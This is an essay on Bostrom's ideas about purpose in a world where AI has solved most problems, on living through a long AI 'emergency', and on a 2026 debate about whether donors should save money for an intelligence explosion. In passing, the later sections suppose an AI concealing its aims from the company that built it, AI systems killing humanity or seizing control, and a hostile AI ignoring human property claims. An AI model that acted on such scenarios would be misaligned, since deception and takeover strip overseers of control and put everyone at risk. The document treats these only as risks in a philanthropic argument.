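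Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. He recommends a culture of leisure, in which people learn to enjoy conversation, nature, art and games. Past growth suggests that wealth alone will not create such a culture. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to become four to eight times richer and hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less, and they have used most of their extra wealth to buy more things, partly to outdo their neighbours.

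Deep redundancy worries him more. He compares everyday necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing your teeth, to the hard shell that supports an insect's soft body. People have always had such necessities, and nobody knows what would give their lives structure without them.

### Bostrom's five answers

Bostrom has five answers to this problem, which he calls "five rings of defence", according to Anthony Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* (2024). The simplest is pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too easily because they picture a drug addict, and that they might change their minds if they could sample what future technology would offer. He told Clearer Thinking that pleasure might be the single most important element of a good life.

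People could also take pleasure in things worth contemplating, such as a beautiful landscape or a mathematical truth, and enhanced minds could appreciate more of both. Someone who lived for centuries might eventually find nothing more of interest in Shakespeare. But Bostrom points out, in a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, that a cup of tea may be worth as much to them on their 200th birthday as on their 100th.

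A life of contemplation is still passive, so Bostrom adds activities that are worth doing for their own sake. Many of these need a goal, and his fourth answer is that people can adopt one. A golfer, for example, decides to get a ball into 18 holes using only golf clubs. Carrying it there by hand would be quicker, but it would not be golf, and in a solved world neither would asking a machine to do it.

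The fifth answer is ties to other people and to traditions. A machine cannot keep a religious fast on someone's behalf, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do so.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive as well as Bostrom expects. If a computer could predict from a woman's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would hold few surprises. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of setting aside zones without the technology, where a climber who fell into a crevasse could die.

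These doubts are more serious for contests than for other activities. Chess players have known for decades that machines play better than they do, and they still enjoy the game. A climber can enjoy a hard route even if she is sure to reach the top.

Hammerton raises the separate question of whether such a life would have meaning. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires producing something of value. If a woman loves her city's parks but machines tend them so perfectly that she can add nothing, her life lacks one of the things Metz's theory requires. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough that she loves and appreciates what is good, and he develops a theory of meaning on which it can be. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but points out that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also does not explain how much pleasure would make up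 for a given loss of meaning, so a reader who cares most about meaning may still prefer a world with some problems left in it.

### Help that only one person can give

Bostrom leaves some room for helping others. Suppose a man's marriage has just ended and he wants his oldest friend to stay for a week. A machine would be more patient and give better advice, but he wants her because she has known him for thirty years and was at the wedding. If she comes, she gives him something he badly wants and could not get without her, which Yudkowsky thought in 2002 was required for real help.

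In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom called relationships one of the more plausible sources of purpose after the transition. He imagined a robot that replaced a child's parent so well that nobody noticed. The child would still have lost something if it matters that a relationship is what it seems to be.

But Bostrom also writes, in a passage Cuthbertson quotes, that parents might slightly harm their children whenever they did the parenting themselves, because a machine would do it better. A mother would then have to weigh her child's gain from better care against the value of their relationship. The old friend would face a similar choice if a week with the machine would make the man happier than a week with her.

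This kind of help also depends on people continuing to want it. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, had a friend who still preferred discussing her problems with him to discussing them with an AI, though she did not feel that way about all her friends. A shared past protects existing relationships, but a child who grew up with machine companions might never want a human one. Bostrom also expects people to be able to reshape their own minds, so the divorced man could edit away his grief instead of calling anyone. Even if people still wanted this help, one woman can be the oldest friend of only a few others, so she could not help thousands of people this way.

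People could create needs on purpose. Alexander describes one person arranging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a difference to someone. He finds this gimmicky, and it has the same fault as the staged rescue that Yudkowsky rejected. Playing for a team that a whole town already loves is a more natural way to matter to other people.

### Whether wellbeing matters more or only takes up more time

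Bostrom's arguments best support the modest claim that a person's own happiness would take up more of her attention. If an hour spent helping others once relieved severe pain but now gives one friend a pleasant evening, she has less reason to spend her time on strangers. This assumes the large problems really are solved. If digital minds lacked legal protection, or the rules for settling space were undecided, she would still have plenty to do for others.

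She might also need to work less on her own happiness, since deep redundancy applies to looking after oneself as much as to looking after others. If machines can keep her fit, teach her Italian and give her pleasure whenever she likes, another hour of effort on herself adds almost nothing. She would have more time for herself but less need to use it on self-improvement. She would still have to choose what kind of life to lead, because a machine that could give her any life would need that choice as input.

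Bostrom's arguments also fit the view that the value of a safe future consists of the wellbeing in it, because they suggest how much better lives could become. He mostly sets aside the end of disease and misery, though he thinks ending them might be reason enough to want such a world. None of this gives a person reason to put her own wellbeing first, since a stranger's joy would be worth as much as hers.

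The remaining possibility is that morality would permit people to favour themselves more. Bostrom's answers to the loss of purpose do not show that it would. He would hardly need to show this for a completely solved world, because ignoring strangers there would deprive them of nothing.

Whether a person's own wellbeing becomes more important in absolute terms depends partly on her moral view. An impartial utilitarian gives her own happiness the same weight as anyone else's, both before and after the transition. Suppose an hour spent on strangers does 100 units of good today and 0.5 after the transition, while an hour spent on herself does 1 unit at both times. After the transition, the hour is better spent on herself, though it does her no more good than before. If technology raised that good to 10 units, her wellbeing would have gained importance in absolute terms. Her view would still require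 her to spend the hour on strangers if the same technology let her do 20 units of good for them.

The end of need would change less for someone who believes her duty to help others is limited. If she owes a tenth of her income to people in need and may spend the rest as she likes, she would be free to spend only that additional tenth. A strict utilitarian who had been giving away nearly everything could keep far more.

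The case for an absolute gain is strongest for someone who counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If a successful transition adds about 1,400 years to the average life, as in Bostrom's model, far more wellbeing is at stake in every existing life, including her own. But that is equally a reason to help everyone else alive today reach the transition.

### Helping first and enjoying life later

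If enjoyment will be plentiful later and the chances to help are disappearing, a person might work for others until the transition and enjoy herself afterwards. Bostrom has followed a version of this plan in his work. He told Bi that since his late teens he has thought of philosophy as having a deadline, because machines or enhanced people would eventually do it better. He therefore concentrated on questions where it might matter to have the answer now instead of in a few hundred years. He added that, like the last bottles of a good champagne, some of the other mysteries may be worth saving if people come to live for a very long time.

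In February 2026 Alexander published *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared they had only a few years to get rich before a few oligarchs owned everything and nobody else could ever catch up. Alexander considers this outcome much less likely than either extinction or plenty for all. He also thinks it would not be so bad, because the worst-off might own a moon in one of the galaxies belonging to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate.

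Alexander argues that if the next few years really were the last chance to get rich, they would also be the last chance to change the world, because anyone who could still change it later could get rich by being paid to do so or not to. But he overlooks what people can do together. A million voters may be able to change a law even though nobody would pay much for any one of their votes. His argument also applies only to futures he considers unlikely. He gives no reason to think that people must lose their influence if everyone shares in the wealth.

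Alexander appeals to the desire for fame. If humanity spreads across millions of galaxies, a vast number of historians will study the few people who lived around the Singularity, and they may remember even small acts. His example is Veronica, who according to legend gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to his crucifixion. By his figures, one in 2,500 American girls now has her name. He imagines a heroine of the 2020s who gets 0.000038501% of the credit for the happy future, or about one part in 2.6 million.

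Wanting fame can distort a person's choices, as wanting Riikonen's "good guy points" could. But Alexander does not ask anyone to put off enjoying life. Along with donating to a cause and making discoveries, he recommends having more fun than anyone has ever had, because people also still remember Aristippus, a Greek philosopher who taught that pleasure was the goal of life.

### A 50% chance of living to see it

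Suppose a woman expects the transition in ten years and has a 50% chance of living through it. If she does, she will have 1,000 very good years, each worth 1 to her. If she works to exhaustion until the transition, each of the ten years before it is worth 0.5. If she keeps time for friends and rest, each is worth 0.9.

| Plan | She dies at the transition | She lives through it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
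| Work to exhaustion | 5 | 1,005 | 505 |
| Keep time for friends and rest | 9 | 1,009 | 509 |

Someone who exhausts herself before the transition loses the equivalent of 4 very good years, whether or not she survives it. That is less than 1% of the good she can expect, on average, from the rest of her life. But if she dies at the transition, she will have lost 44% of the good that the rest of her life could have held. If she survives, the 1,000 years that follow do not make up for the loss, because she would have had them anyway. The sacrifice would be worth it for her own sake only if her extra work raised the chance of survival by at least 0.4 percentage points, which hardly anyone could achieve.

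The benefit to others may still justify the sacrifice. If her extra work raised everyone's chance of reaching the later period by one in a billion, eight billion people would together gain 8,000 years in expectation. An altruist could reasonably give up 4 of her own years for that, if the extra work really helps.

Some pleasures can be postponed, such as reading a particular novel for the first time. If someone can either enjoy the novel now for certain or save it for a period she has an even chance of reaching, she should save it only if she expects to enjoy it more than twice as much then.

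### Living through a long emergency

People already disagreed in July 2022 about whether extra work helps. Anna Salamon had been thinking since about 2008 about how to get more people involved in AI safety, and several of those people had told her they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) argued that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it.

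Someone with a deadline in five hours may do well to skip sleep, but if the deadline is a year away, she will get more done by sleeping tonight. Similarly, a woman who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows what would help, so working long hours at a mind-numbing job may be worth it. If she did not know what would help, she would do better to stay healthy, curious and close to her friends, because she could not tell which abilities she would need.

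Salamon thought the most dangerous period for AI might be a couple of years away or more than thirty. She also thought people had a poor idea of how to make AI safe. For both reasons, but mainly the second, she wanted them to keep up their hobbies and friendships and go on pursuing love and children.

The uncertain date is a serious problem for anyone who postpones her life. Someone who put everything on hold for two years in July 2022 would have reached July 2024 with the transition still ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recalls that RAND Corporation employees who planned nuclear strategy during the Cold War did not save for retirement because they did not expect to live that long. Religious believers who expected Judgment Day soon also often made poor decisions. He thinks a small but real risk of catastrophe should not radically change how people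 live unless their actions affect that risk.

Buck Shlegeris commented on Salamon's post that a lot of burnout might be worth accepting. Some people would be good enough to hire if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked only 35. They might do the most good by trying this and leaving the field if they couldn't keep it up, especially if many more people would be available to do the work later.

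Which pace contributes more depends on when the transition comes. Someone who works 60 hours a week and burns out after five years has worked as many hours as she would have in about eight and a half years at 35 hours a week. Counting hours alone, she contributes more at the faster pace only if the transition comes within those eight and a half years.

Salamon replied that she had once made a similar bet. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because by then she would be a negligible part of the effort. In 2022 she still thought her contribution mattered. She added that the field needed people who could notice when a project had stopped making sense, and she expected to find more of them among those working 35 hours a week. *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) develops this point, arguing that people are often unsure whether their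 work helps or harms, and that trying very hard makes them worse at finding out.

Another commenter, steven0461, asked how an hour spent on Egyptology could be more useful than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. Rest keeps people able to work, but most hobbies are harder to defend as a way to make AI safer. A better defense is that they are part of a good life that a person may not get the chance to have later.

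Rob Bensinger objected to treating life before and after advanced AI as two separate worlds. A mother who wants her children to live long and happy lives already has an ordinary reason to care about AI risk. He also thought many people asked too little of themselves and needed something closer to the opposite advice.

Salamon answered with her own experience. Around 2016 she very much wanted to try for a child, but she expected AI soon and thought she could help to make it safe, so she decided to wait until after the singularity. She had examined her feelings and consulted people who knew her, and for several years the decision seemed to do no harm. Then she realised that she had slid into a kind of depression and found it hard to care about anything, including her work. One person's account cannot show how often this happens, and she admitted that her advice against postponing such goals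 was probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. But if postponing a child did cause her depression, it also harmed the work she had postponed it for.

Even if the later period arrives, it will be too late for some things. Medicine may by then let a woman have a child at seventy, but her father may have died without meeting his grandchild. Delay harms friendships too. In Bostrom's solved world, people would want one another's help largely because of the past they shared. Someone who neglects her friends for ten years may find that nobody in that world particularly wants her company.

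## 2026: The dispute over saving donations for an intelligence explosion

Invested money can grow, so a donor who expects an intelligence explosion might do more good by investing now and giving later, provided that the money is still useful then. Many people faced this choice in 2026 because AI companies were making their founders and staff rich.

### New fortunes from AI

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values these pledges at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. For comparison, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on global health and AI safety, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014.

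More money may follow. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. A nonprofit foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values that stake at about $130 billion. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that wealth from leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give.

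Most of Anthropic's founders and staff cannot spend much of this wealth yet. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), the founders together sold $1.96 billion of stock in the listing, less than 2% of what they have pledged. They can sell 29% of their remaining shares about 180 days after the listing, around mid-May 2027, which would bring in about $40 billion at the offer price.

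Employees could sell 10% of their locked-up shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Pollard notes that many of them cannot sell or even give away most of their shares until spring. Larger holders can start earlier. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts about 1.3 billion shares that unlock in four batches between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion that unlock just after the annual results.

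Nobody knows how much of the pledged money will reach charities. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the pledges are described in the company's filing as voluntary and revocable, with no specified timing or recipients. The value of the founders' pledge also changes with the share price. It was worth about $150 billion at the first public trade on 19 November, when the shares sold for $111.50, and about $111 billion on 24 November, when they closed at $81.91.

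### MacAskill and Davidson's case for waiting

In July 2026, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI may advance, discussed their early research on this choice in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argued that large donors should spend most of their money during the explosion.

Yudkowsky's advice to help before the Singularity divides time into before and after. MacAskill and Davidson focus more on the period in between, when AI can already do most intellectual work but has not yet settled the future. They argue that donors should therefore not treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a hard deadline. If the intelligence explosion lasted three years, a donor could still act during those years, with far more capable help than she has today.

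They also think that a donor who takes the technology seriously should expect her investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market has not yet priced in what AI will do. Suppose there is an even chance that her savings will be intact and useful when she needs them. By the *R* × *k* × *s* test, if her savings grow tenfold, waiting is better as long as each dollar does more than a fifth as much good during the explosion as it does now, and if they grow a hundredfold, the threshold falls to a fiftieth.

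MacAskill and Davidson give several reasons why a dollar might even do more good during the intelligence explosion. The main one is that charities would no longer struggle to hire people. At $200,000 a year per researcher, $10 billion would pay for 50,000 years of work on AI safety, but a donor offering that money today could not find enough qualified people. Once AI systems could do the same work, she could run as many copies of them as she could afford.

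She could also direct them towards work that markets neglect. Forethought suggests computer security, defences against engineered germs, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. MacAskill and Davidson would also speed up research in subjects that need little equipment, such as population ethics and social choice theory. Population ethics is about how to compare futures with different numbers of people, and social choice theory is about how groups can combine their members' preferences. An answer in either subject could help people decide how to settle space or give digital minds a vote.

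Prices would change as intellectual work became cheap, and MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions. They think, for example, that the patent system would stop making sense. A patent lets a company charge high prices for about 20 years to recover the cost of its research. If AI made the research cheap, patients would keep paying those prices long after the company had recovered its costs. A donor who noticed this before governments might buy the rights to a drug and let anyone make it.

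They also worry that only a small elite might have superintelligent advice on medicine, money and strategy. If a landlord had such an adviser and his tenants did not, he could win every negotiation with them. Donors might then do a lot of good by paying for ordinary people's access, which nobody can buy yet because the advisers do not exist.

In an unpublished draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The charitable funding platform Manifund, which saw the draft, reports this figure in its reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. A donor with $10 billion would give $500 million by then and keep the rest invested. MacAskill still thinks some opportunities are worth taking now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth each year. He also expects some of the best gifts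 today to be those that let a donor give faster and more effectively during the explosion.

He and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, and their other arguments suggest why. Someone with $5,000 can give it to a good charity today without using up the charity's opportunities or forcing it to hire anyone. But a donor with $10 billion would soon run out of such charities, so she has more to gain from AI that can do the work.

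### How fast the money would grow

Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. A tenfold rise would take it to $15 trillion and a hundredfold rise to $150 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. An intelligence explosion could make the world rich enough to support such valuations. Suppose companies making AI, chips and robots hold 3% of the world's capital today and will eventually hold nearly all of it. An investor who owned only those companies could become about 30 times richer even if the world's total wealth didn't grow.

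But she would have to own the right companies. Firms that do not exist yet might make most of the profits, and existing ones might issue so many new shares to raise money that each old share would be worth much less. Past returns are also poor evidence of what she will earn, since other investors can see the same record and have already bid up the price. One reader of the Manifund post argued that if such high returns were easy to get without much risk, everyone in MacAskill's position should set up a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

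That objection works well against a claim to be good at picking shares, but MacAskill and Davidson make the narrower claim that most investors do not believe in an intelligence explosion and so undervalue investments that would profit from one. A donor who expects an intelligence explosion has a reason to invest that other people lack, though investors with a great deal of money at stake have looked at the same evidence and disagreed.

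Her savings could also lose value just when she needed them. People who bought Anthropic shares in the first public trade, at $111.50, had lost 27% by the close on 24 November. A donor whose promised payment for a laboratory was due that week would have had to sell at the lower price.

Even if returns are as high as MacAskill and Davidson expect, a donor who waits may not gain more influence. Manifund points out that most donors who believe in an intelligence explosion already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow as fast as hers. Many others have promised to give but cannot sell their shares yet. Manifund imagines a donor who could provide half of all the philanthropic funding this year by giving $1 billion. If she waited for her money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give would have grown tenfold too.

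The table measures her influence by her share of the funding, as Manifund does, and adds two variations.

| What happens | Her money | All the funding that year | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives now | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| She waits and AI shares rise tenfold | $10 billion | About $1 trillion | 1% |
| She waits and AI shares rise a hundredfold | $100 billion | About $10 trillion | 1% |
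| AI shares rise tenfold but others spend only a tenth of their money | $10 billion | $110 billion | 9% |

In this example, it makes no difference whether AI stocks rise tenfold or a hundredfold. Her share falls because other people's wealth becomes available to spend. Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year gives a similar result. If that money also grew tenfold, her share would be just under 3%.

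Measuring influence by share of funding follows approximately from the assumption Cotton-Barratt used for research, that each doubling of the total work adds the same chance of success. Under this assumption, cheaper AI labour isn't a reason to wait, because it makes everyone's money go further. Trammell's reasoning also favours giving now. In his argument, patient donors wait because impatient ones are already spending heavily, but in this case most of the spending will come later.

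MacAskill and Davidson also worry that new money could crowd out a donor's gifts, that a richer world might offer worse opportunities, and that too much spending could attract grifters or distort a field. They disagree with Manifund about how serious these problems are.

The answer depends on how much the other donors spend, and on what. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away nearly everything, although he expects the sense of danger around AI to make its new donors act sooner. Donors may also choose very different causes. According to the American Treasury Secretary, at least one of Anthropic's founders will soon donate to a government savings programme for children. That gift would not reduce the influence of a donor who wants to protect digital minds, and $10 billion might still be half of everything spent on her cause in 2030.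 Manifund's argument is strongest for AI safety, which many of the new donors already care about.

### How much good each dollar would do

Manifund thinks a large donor should give 30% to 50% of her budget before the end of 2029, six to ten times as much as MacAskill suggests. Much of its case is that some work takes time and can't be sped up by spending more later. A new charity has to work out what to do, find out whether anybody wants what it offers, and earn the trust of its staff and the public. Donors also learn by giving, since they can see which grants worked.

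The charity GiveDirectly, for example, sends cash to poor households. People need a mobile phone to receive the money, and the charity can supply one for about $15. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly has secured investment to build a supply chain for many more phones because it hopes for a surge in donations. Phones for ten million households would cost about $150 million. Without phones, a donor with billions of dollars in 2030 could not send money to those households, even with excellent AI advice.

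A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gave examples from disaster preparation, such as growing crops in nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Crops take a season to grow no matter how many researchers work on them. The commenter also expected the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise a lot as artificial general intelligence approached, so the results would be most valuable when it was too late to start the work.

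MacAskill has a similar worry, and told Davidson that his whole line of reasoning might fail if giving well depends on learning from the real world one step at a time. Suppose a donor has to run a programme for two years to see whether it works, then change it and run it again. Five rounds would take ten years, and a million AI researchers could shorten this only by reducing the number of rounds needed. If an explosion lasted two years, the donor would have time for only one round.

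This makes the disagreement smaller than it appears from the percentages. MacAskill accepts that gifts that prepare for later giving are often the best ones available now. Manifund replies that most good gifts today already do this, because a grant to a safety charity pays for useful work and trains people who can lead larger projects later. If that is right, MacAskill's own reasoning supports giving more than 5%.

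Manifund is less convincing on how donors could spend so much. Its most obvious example is politics, because it expects $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections and probably far more in 2028, and thinks wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. But heavily funded campaigns are a poor place to look for neglected opportunities, and some of the new money cannot go to them, since Anthropic says its public benefit fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own grant-making programme, or buying a college.

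To spend 30% to 50% of their pledge by the end of 2029, the founders would have to give $34 billion to $56 billion. They cannot sell much before May 2027, so they would have to give about $13 billion to $21 billion a year after that. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has taken twelve years to direct about $8 billion. Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that spending charitable money well is hard. One donor with $1 billion could follow Manifund's advice much more easily than all the new donors could at once.

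The two sides also disagree about whether people would still make the decisions. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually let an aligned AI run her foundation. Manifund objects that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. The plan would be reckless if people could not yet trust the AI, but if they could trust it completely, they would already have solved much of the problem the money was for.

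MacAskill and Davidson's plan works best when AI systems can do excellent research but people can still check the results. For example, thousands of AI systems might search a new model for hidden flaws while a human team tests each flaw they report. It is uncertain how long this stage would last. If AI went from needing close supervision to being impossible to supervise within three months, few donors would have time to organise anything. Anthropic's founders might be unable to donate during such a fast intelligence explosion if it happened early in 2027, because they could not sell their shares until it was over.

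A donor might also lose her wish to give while she waits. To prevent this, Forethought suggests irrevocably handing control of the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. Anthropic's founders have so far kept the right to change their minds. Its early hires have had a strong incentive to commit early, because the company offered to add three dollars to every dollar they donated. By giving $1 million, one of them could bring $4 million to charity without waiting for investments to grow.

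### Whether people would survive to use it

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected MacAskill's advice more bluntly than Manifund did. In a passage that a reader posted under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* on 15 August 2026, he argued that anyone who expects an explosion soon should spend charitable money as fast as possible to make it go well. He accepted that investors might make a lot of money by waiting. But he thought that by then "the points of highest leverage will be gone", because people would be dead or have lost control, or else they would be winning and have plenty of funding.

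Mowshowitz's conclusion depends on his claim about leverage as well as on the risk of death. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone or takes control before a donor spends her savings. This halves the expected value of waiting. If her savings have grown tenfold and each dollar is as useful as before, waiting still does five times as much good on average as giving now. With these figures, giving now is better only if a dollar does less than a fifth as much good during the explosion as it does today.

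Money saved for the explosion could easily do less good than money given now, because early giving might lower the risk itself. Suppose giving $1 billion now would cut the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, by paying for safety methods that companies then build into their systems. During the explosion, $10 billion might cut it by only half a point, because the companies would already have chosen their methods and be too rushed to change them. Giving now would then do twice as much good, even though the donor would have ten times as much money later.

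Mowshowitz's description leaves out the period that interests MacAskill most, after the explosion has begun but before anyone has won or lost. A well-timed gift could matter enormously then. For example, a company might discover that its newest model was hiding its aims and need independent experts to examine it within a week. A donor who had saved money could pay for them immediately, but the company would have to trust those experts, and someone would have had to fund their training years earlier.

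Another commenter on the same post instead traced the disagreement to MacAskill's view that improving a surviving future may matter more than preventing extinction. Someone who agrees with him worries relatively less about dying before she can spend her money. She might also see more clearly how to improve the future once the explosion is under way.

This explains part of MacAskill's position, but caring about flourishing is not always a reason to wait. How good the future is may depend largely on who controls the first superintelligence and whether rival countries agree to share power, and MacAskill has argued that people have to settle these questions early. Waiting makes more sense for problems that nobody understands yet. A donor who wants good laws for digital minds may learn more about what those minds need in the first year of an intelligence explosion than in the ten years before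 it.

Mowshowitz also opposes investing in AI companies because it could speed up the technology that donors are trying to make safe. The effect depends on who sells the shares. Anthropic (2026) reported that its share offering had a final size of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The founders sold only about 24 million of them, so the company received roughly $90 billion before fees. A donor who bought shares in the offering helped to pay for more AI development. If she bought them on the market a week later, her money went to another investor, though her purchase would have helped support the share price and so made it slightly easier for the company to raise more.

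He does not object to hedging, or to people saving for their own use. He thinks someone who expects the transition soon can reasonably keep enough to live on for a long time afterwards, but should not postpone donating.

### Spreading gifts over an uncertain date

A donor who finds both sides partly convincing can spread her gifts over time. Early gifts have longer to produce further benefits, while she can choose later ones with better information. If she doesn't know which advantage is greater, she might give the same amount every year until the transition. This is easy if she knows the date. She gives 20% of her starting wealth each year if the transition is five years away, or 10% if it is ten.

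Suppose she thinks the two dates are equally likely. She can put half her money on each schedule, which means giving 10% + 5% = 15% of her starting wealth in each of the first five years. If the transition has not come by then, she gives 5% a year for another five. If it comes at the earlier date, she will have a quarter of her money unspent.

Few people would be sure that only two dates were possible. If her median forecast is seven years, and she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the transition will come between three and a half and fourteen years from now, then by the same method she should give about 18% in the first year. She would have given about half by the end of the third year. That is the top of the range Manifund recommends, though Manifund reaches its figure differently. She should redo the calculation each year, because each year without a transition rules out some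 early dates.

The method assumes that her money earns nothing before the transition and will be worthless after it. An annual return of 5% barely changes the results, but returns as large as MacAskill and Davidson expect would change them a great deal. If her savings doubled every year, the quarter she had left after five years would be worth far more than everything she started with, so it would be very important to know whether she could still use it.

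In their view, "the transition" must also mean the end of the explosion, when the last good opportunities close. If a donor expects artificial general intelligence in five years and three more years of useful work after it, she should plan for eight years. Mowshowitz would have her plan for less than five years, because he thinks the best opportunities come before the explosion.

### Money for the world after the explosion

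Some donors have considered waiting even longer, in the hope of buying influence over distant galaxies. A rough calculation shows the appeal. Suppose humanity can reach four billion galaxies and sells them all to the highest bidders, and everyone bids all they have. Someone with a billionth of the world's wealth would get four galaxies. If the world's wealth is about $500 trillion today, a billionth of it is $500,000, which many engineers at AI companies already have. Such an engineer could fill her four galaxies with happy people, whatever the other owners did with theirs.

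Her influence would depend on her share of the world's wealth, whereas in Manifund's example it depends on her share of charitable funding. AI stocks could therefore be a good investment for this purpose even if every other altruist owned them too. If AI stocks rose 30 times as much as everything else, altruists would own a larger share of the world's wealth, though none would gain relative to the others.

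But nobody has agreed to sell galaxies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim other worlds as national territory, and lawyers still argue about what private owners may claim. Governments might divide space equally. With eight billion people and four billion galaxies, everyone would get half a galaxy, and the engineer's $500,000 would not increase her share. Governments might also keep space as common property, or give it to whoever sent the first probes. A government with an army of robots could take what it wanted, and a hostile AI would have no reason to honour anyone's savings.

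Each of these possibilities lowers *s*, the chance that the money survives and still serves its purpose, but the possible gain is so large that even a small chance may seem enough. If the engineer puts the chance of an auction at one in a thousand, her expected holding is 0.004 galaxies, or 400 million stars, assuming a hundred billion stars per galaxy. Compared with figures like these, almost any gift to people alive today looks tiny unless it also affects the distant future.

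Some gifts might do so, such as paying for careful work on the rules for dividing space. If those rules are still undecided, that work could affect all four billion galaxies. A donation that raised the chance of a good system by one in a billion would be worth as much as four galaxies, a thousand times her expected holding from saving. It would also help in some futures where her savings were worthless, because good rules do not depend on her owning anything. Nobody can measure such a small change in the odds, but the chance that a court will recognise her claim to a galaxy is just as hard to estimate.
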